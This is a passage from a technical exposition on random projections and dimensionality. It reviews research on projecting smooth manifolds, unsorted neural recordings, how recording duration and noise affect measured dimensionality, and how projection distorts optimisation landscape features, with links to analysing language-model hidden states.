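The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma covers a finite set of points, but neural activity during a reach traces a continuous path of infinitely many points. In *Random projections of random manifolds*, Lahiri, Gao and Ganguli (2016) extend the guarantee to such paths and to smooth surfaces. They divide the surface into small cells. All the lines from one cell to another are nearly parallel, so a projection stretches them by nearly the same factor, and it is enough to bound the distortion of one line per pair of cells. Lines within a cell lie almost along the surface, so a separate argument about flat subspaces covers them. A union bound then adds up the chances of failure over a finite number of cells.

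For a surface with p dimensions in a space of width d, their approximate bound on the required projection dimension is

k = 16 [ln V + ln(1/δ) + p ln(9√3 e d/(ε√p))] / ε².

Here δ is the allowed chance of failure and e is about 2.718. V, which is much like the NTC, is the size of the surface in units of the distance over which it changes direction. In this formula ε is the largest relative error in a length rather than a squared length.

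Lahiri and colleagues tested the bound on randomly generated smooth surfaces in 1,000 dimensions. They projected each surface with 100 random matrices at various values of k up to 200, recorded the worst error on the surface each time, and found the smallest k that kept this error within 20% in 95 of 100 projections. In a second set of tests they varied the width from 200 to 20,000. The results roughly followed

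k ≈ (1.2 ln V + 2.5p)/ε².

For a curve with V = 10, the fitted formula gives about 130 dimensions, while the bound gives about 7,000, which is uninformative for data with only 1,000 dimensions. Across the tests, the bound was about 100 times too large, and an earlier bound by Baraniuk and Wakin was more than 100 times larger still. The fitted formula doesn't contain the width, which agrees with the earlier result that the error of a Gaussian projection is independent of d.

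Part of the excess comes from the argument about flat subspaces, which limits the worst relative error in length to about 4√(p/k), while random matrix theory gives a typical value of √(p/k). If the hidden states of the running example lay exactly in a 50-dimensional subspace, the worst error at k = 256 would typically be √(50/256), or 44%. A squared distance of 100 could then come out between about 31 and 208. The lemma's formula gave a similar range, 23 to 177, but only for the 10,000 tokens on the list. The subspace result covers every token whose state lies in the subspace, including tokens that the analyst collects later and projects with the same matrix.

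The results for curved surfaces are harder to apply to language models because the division into cells requires smoothness. A monkey's neural activity changes gradually during a reach, whereas hidden states may jump from one token to the next.

### Electrodes that mix several neurons

An electrode often picks up several nearby neurons. Researchers usually separate them by spike sorting, which assigns each electrical pulse, or spike, to a neuron by its shape. Sorting 100 channels by hand can take several hours, and experts often disagree about the result. In *Accurate estimation of neural population dynamics without spike sorting*, Trautmann, Stavisky and colleagues (2019) asked whether studies of whole populations need this step. The alternative is to count every time the voltage crosses a threshold, which combines the spikes of all the neurons near the electrode.

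This sum is also a linear projection, but it lacks the random signs that protect a seeded projection. Suppose two neurons change their firing rates by a and b between two conditions. The squared change on the electrode is

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab.

With random signs, the last term averages to zero for any a and b. An electrode adds the neurons' responses without random signs, so the term averages to zero only if those responses are unrelated. A seeded projection works for any data fixed in advance because its matrix is random, whereas a recording relies on randomness in the brain's responses.

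Trautmann and colleagues simulated this with 200 channels. Each neuron responded most strongly to one value of a single task parameter, such as the direction of a reach. With six neurons per channel, the channels reproduced the geometry of the population accurately when the responses were uncorrelated or had a correlation of 0.8. At a correlation of −0.2, the geometry was much more distorted because the responses on each channel cancelled out. The sum of n equally variable responses with pairwise correlation ρ has n(1 + (n − 1)ρ) times the variance of one response, which is zero for n = 6 and ρ = −0.2.

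The researchers found no such cancellation among neighbouring neurons in real data. In the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for eight targets, sorted and unsorted signals gave similar trajectories of population activity. Distortion was larger for Neuropixels probes, whose recording sites are so close together that many neurons appear on several channels. These channels partly repeat one another, so they provide fewer independent projections. The researchers also repeated the analyses of three published studies of arm movements with unsorted signals and reached the same conclusions. *Multiunit Frontal Eye Field Activity Codes the Visuomotor Transformation*, a study of eye movements, reports broadly similar results, with some caveats.

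The unsorted signals don't show which neuron produced each spike, so ten spikes on a channel may come from one neuron or six. Trautmann and colleagues exclude questions about single neurons from their claim. They also limit it to activity that has few dimensions relative to the number of channels and varies smoothly over time and across conditions.

This is good evidence that adding up the activity of a few neurons distorts population trajectories only slightly. It is weaker evidence about the much larger reduction from millions of neurons to hundreds, because the sorted and unsorted signals came from the same electrodes. If the electrodes had missed an important group of neurons, neither signal would have included its activity.

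### Low dimension or short recordings

All these results rely on neural activity having few dimensions. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026) question what the measurements of low dimension mean in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*. They calculate the effective rank of activity in a simulated network with random connections, and include the fact that a recording lasts only a limited time. For recordings of duration T, well above the time τ over which the activity stays similar to itself, their result amounts to

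1/r_T ≈ 1/r + τ/T,

where r is the effective rank over an unlimited recording and r_T is the measured one. This has the same form as the correction for a limited number of items in the section on population statistics, with T/τ as the number of independent items.

In the cortex τ is often about 100 milliseconds, and a reach lasts about a second, so T/τ is only about 10.

| Effective rank over unlimited time | Measured at T/τ = 10 | Measured at T/τ = 100 |
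|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 8.3 | 33 |
| 200 | 9.5 | 67 |

A one-second recording therefore gives a low effective rank whatever the long-run value is. In the simulations, random networks of 800 neurons had effective ranks as low as those from monkey motor cortex, although the model didn't match the data for windows shorter than τ. This agreement is weak evidence for random wiring, because the possible values at these durations span a range of only about 3. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman conclude that current data cannot distinguish between network structures, and recommend reporting dimensionality over several durations.

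A random projection has to preserve only the activity that occurred, so the low dimension of a short recording helps even if it results from the short duration. With 200 randomly oriented neurons and an effective rank of 8.3, the earlier formula gives a correlation of 0.98 between true and recorded squared distances. If a longer and more varied experiment raised the effective rank to 200, the correlation would fall to 0.71. So a few hundred neurons may not be enough for complex tasks, even if they are enough for simple ones. Gao and Ganguli also expect richer tasks to produce more dimensions, although they predict that the number of neurons needed would grow slowly.

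The duration formula also matters for hidden states. If neighbouring tokens in a text have similar states, 10,000 tokens from a few long documents contain fewer independent items than 10,000 from different documents, and may give a lower effective rank.

### Noise in recordings

Neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture or makes the same movement, but a language model given the same text returns the same hidden states, apart from tiny numerical differences. Brain recordings therefore contain error from variation between repetitions, which projected hidden states do not.

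Guo and Schütt explain in *Representational geometry & noise*, a tutorial from the teaching organization Neuromatch Academy, that noise makes patterns look further apart than they are. Suppose 100 neurons respond identically on average to two pictures, each neuron's noise has variance 1, and the experimenter averages 50 repetitions of each picture. The true squared distance is zero, but the measured one averages 2 × 100/50 = 4. Projection error differs from noise in that two identical hidden states remain identical after projection.

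Guo and Schütt remove the bias by splitting the repetitions into two sets, as in the split-half correction of effective rank, and taking the inner product of the differences computed from each set. They also say that brain scans may be random projections, because each voxel, or small block of a scan, averages many neurons. This is true only to the extent that voxels average random sets of neurons.

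More neurons can partly make up for noise. Gao and Ganguli consider single trials in which P stimuli produce activity near a p-dimensional subspace. They find that accurate estimates from k neurons roughly require k and P to each exceed p, and the signal-to-noise ratio times √(kP) to exceed p. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1 and p = 20, kP must exceed 40,000, which is the product for 200 neurons and 200 stimuli.

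### Optimisation landscapes

Optimisation researchers often have to minimise a function whose formula they don't know. Exploratory landscape analysis helps them choose a method by sampling points, evaluating the function at each one, and computing features that describe its shape, such as whether it has one valley or many. Many of these features require a lot of computation or become unreliable when the points have many coordinates, so some researchers first project the points to fewer coordinates.

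Olarte Rodríguez, Jankovic and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Dimensionality Reduction via Random Projections Preserve Landscape Features?* They used 15 variants of each of 24 standard test functions in 20 dimensions, for 360 problems in total. They drew 40 samples of 200 points and 40 of 2,000, and projected them to 2, 5 and 10 dimensions with 40 Gaussian matrices for each target dimension. Each projected point kept the function value from its original position.

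The theory predicts severe errors here. The points spread almost evenly over a 20-dimensional cube, so they have no low-dimensional structure that would reduce the error. For 200 points, the lemma's formula requires more than 127 dimensions at any distortion below 1. The chi-square law gives the error of one squared distance. Combining that error with the spread of squared distances in the cube, about 26%, gives the correlation between squared distances before and after projection.

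| Projected dimension | Error of a squared distance | Correlation with the true squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.25 |

Most features changed considerably, and those based on fitted models were among the worst affected. For example, a linear model perfectly fits a function that is linear in all 20 coordinates. After projection to 10 dimensions, the best linear model explains on average only half of the variance, and after projection to 2 dimensions only a tenth, so the function would look irregular even though it is linear. Features that describe the regions of low function values also varied widely. Those based on each point's nearest better neighbour changed less, but still noticeably, as we would expect because projection alters neighbour rankings.

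Projection can also create false valleys. For example, the function x² + y² is 0 at (0, 0) and 18 at (3, −3). Adding the coordinates sends both points to zero, so a smooth bowl appears to have two very different heights at one place. Olarte Rodríguez and colleagues show the same effect with a two-dimensional test function whose projection onto a line has several false valleys.

Some features were stable, for different reasons. The mean, spread and other distribution features of the function values cannot change, because they don't use the points' positions. The intercept of a linear model barely changed because the sampled points were centred near zero. Dispersion ratios, which compare the average distance among the best points with the average distance among all points, were also stable. The same matrix projects the points used in both averages, so part of the error cancels.

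The stability of the share of variance along the first principal direction may be misleading. If this share depended only on the points' positions, it would rise from less than 10% in 20 dimensions to about a quarter after projection to 10. Its stability suggests that it is dominated by the function values, which are not projected.

Olarte Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that features based on thresholds and aggregation tend to be more stable than those based on neighbourhoods, connected regions or fitted models. Their main example is information content features, which measure ruggedness from changes in the function value along a path through the sample. But for a function with many valleys, one of these features rose steadily as the projected dimension fell. Averaging over many points reduced the random variation but did not remove the bias, as happens with effective rank.

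Another example shows that a stable value can be misleading. One feature compares how well a straight and a curved boundary separate the best 10% of points from the rest. For a simple bowl-shaped function, samples of 200 and 2,000 points gave increasingly similar averages of this feature after projection, but these averages differed from the value that the larger sample gave in the original space. An analyst who saw only the projected results could conclude from the agreement that 200 points were enough.

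The same risk arises when researchers relate projected hidden states to a quantity that the projection doesn't change, such as the model's error on the next token. A linear model fitted to the projected states may explain little of that error, even if the full states predict it well, because the relevant directions are missing. This loss of accuracy should be smaller than in these test problems when the states' effective rank is far below k, but a direction with little variance can still matter for the prediction.
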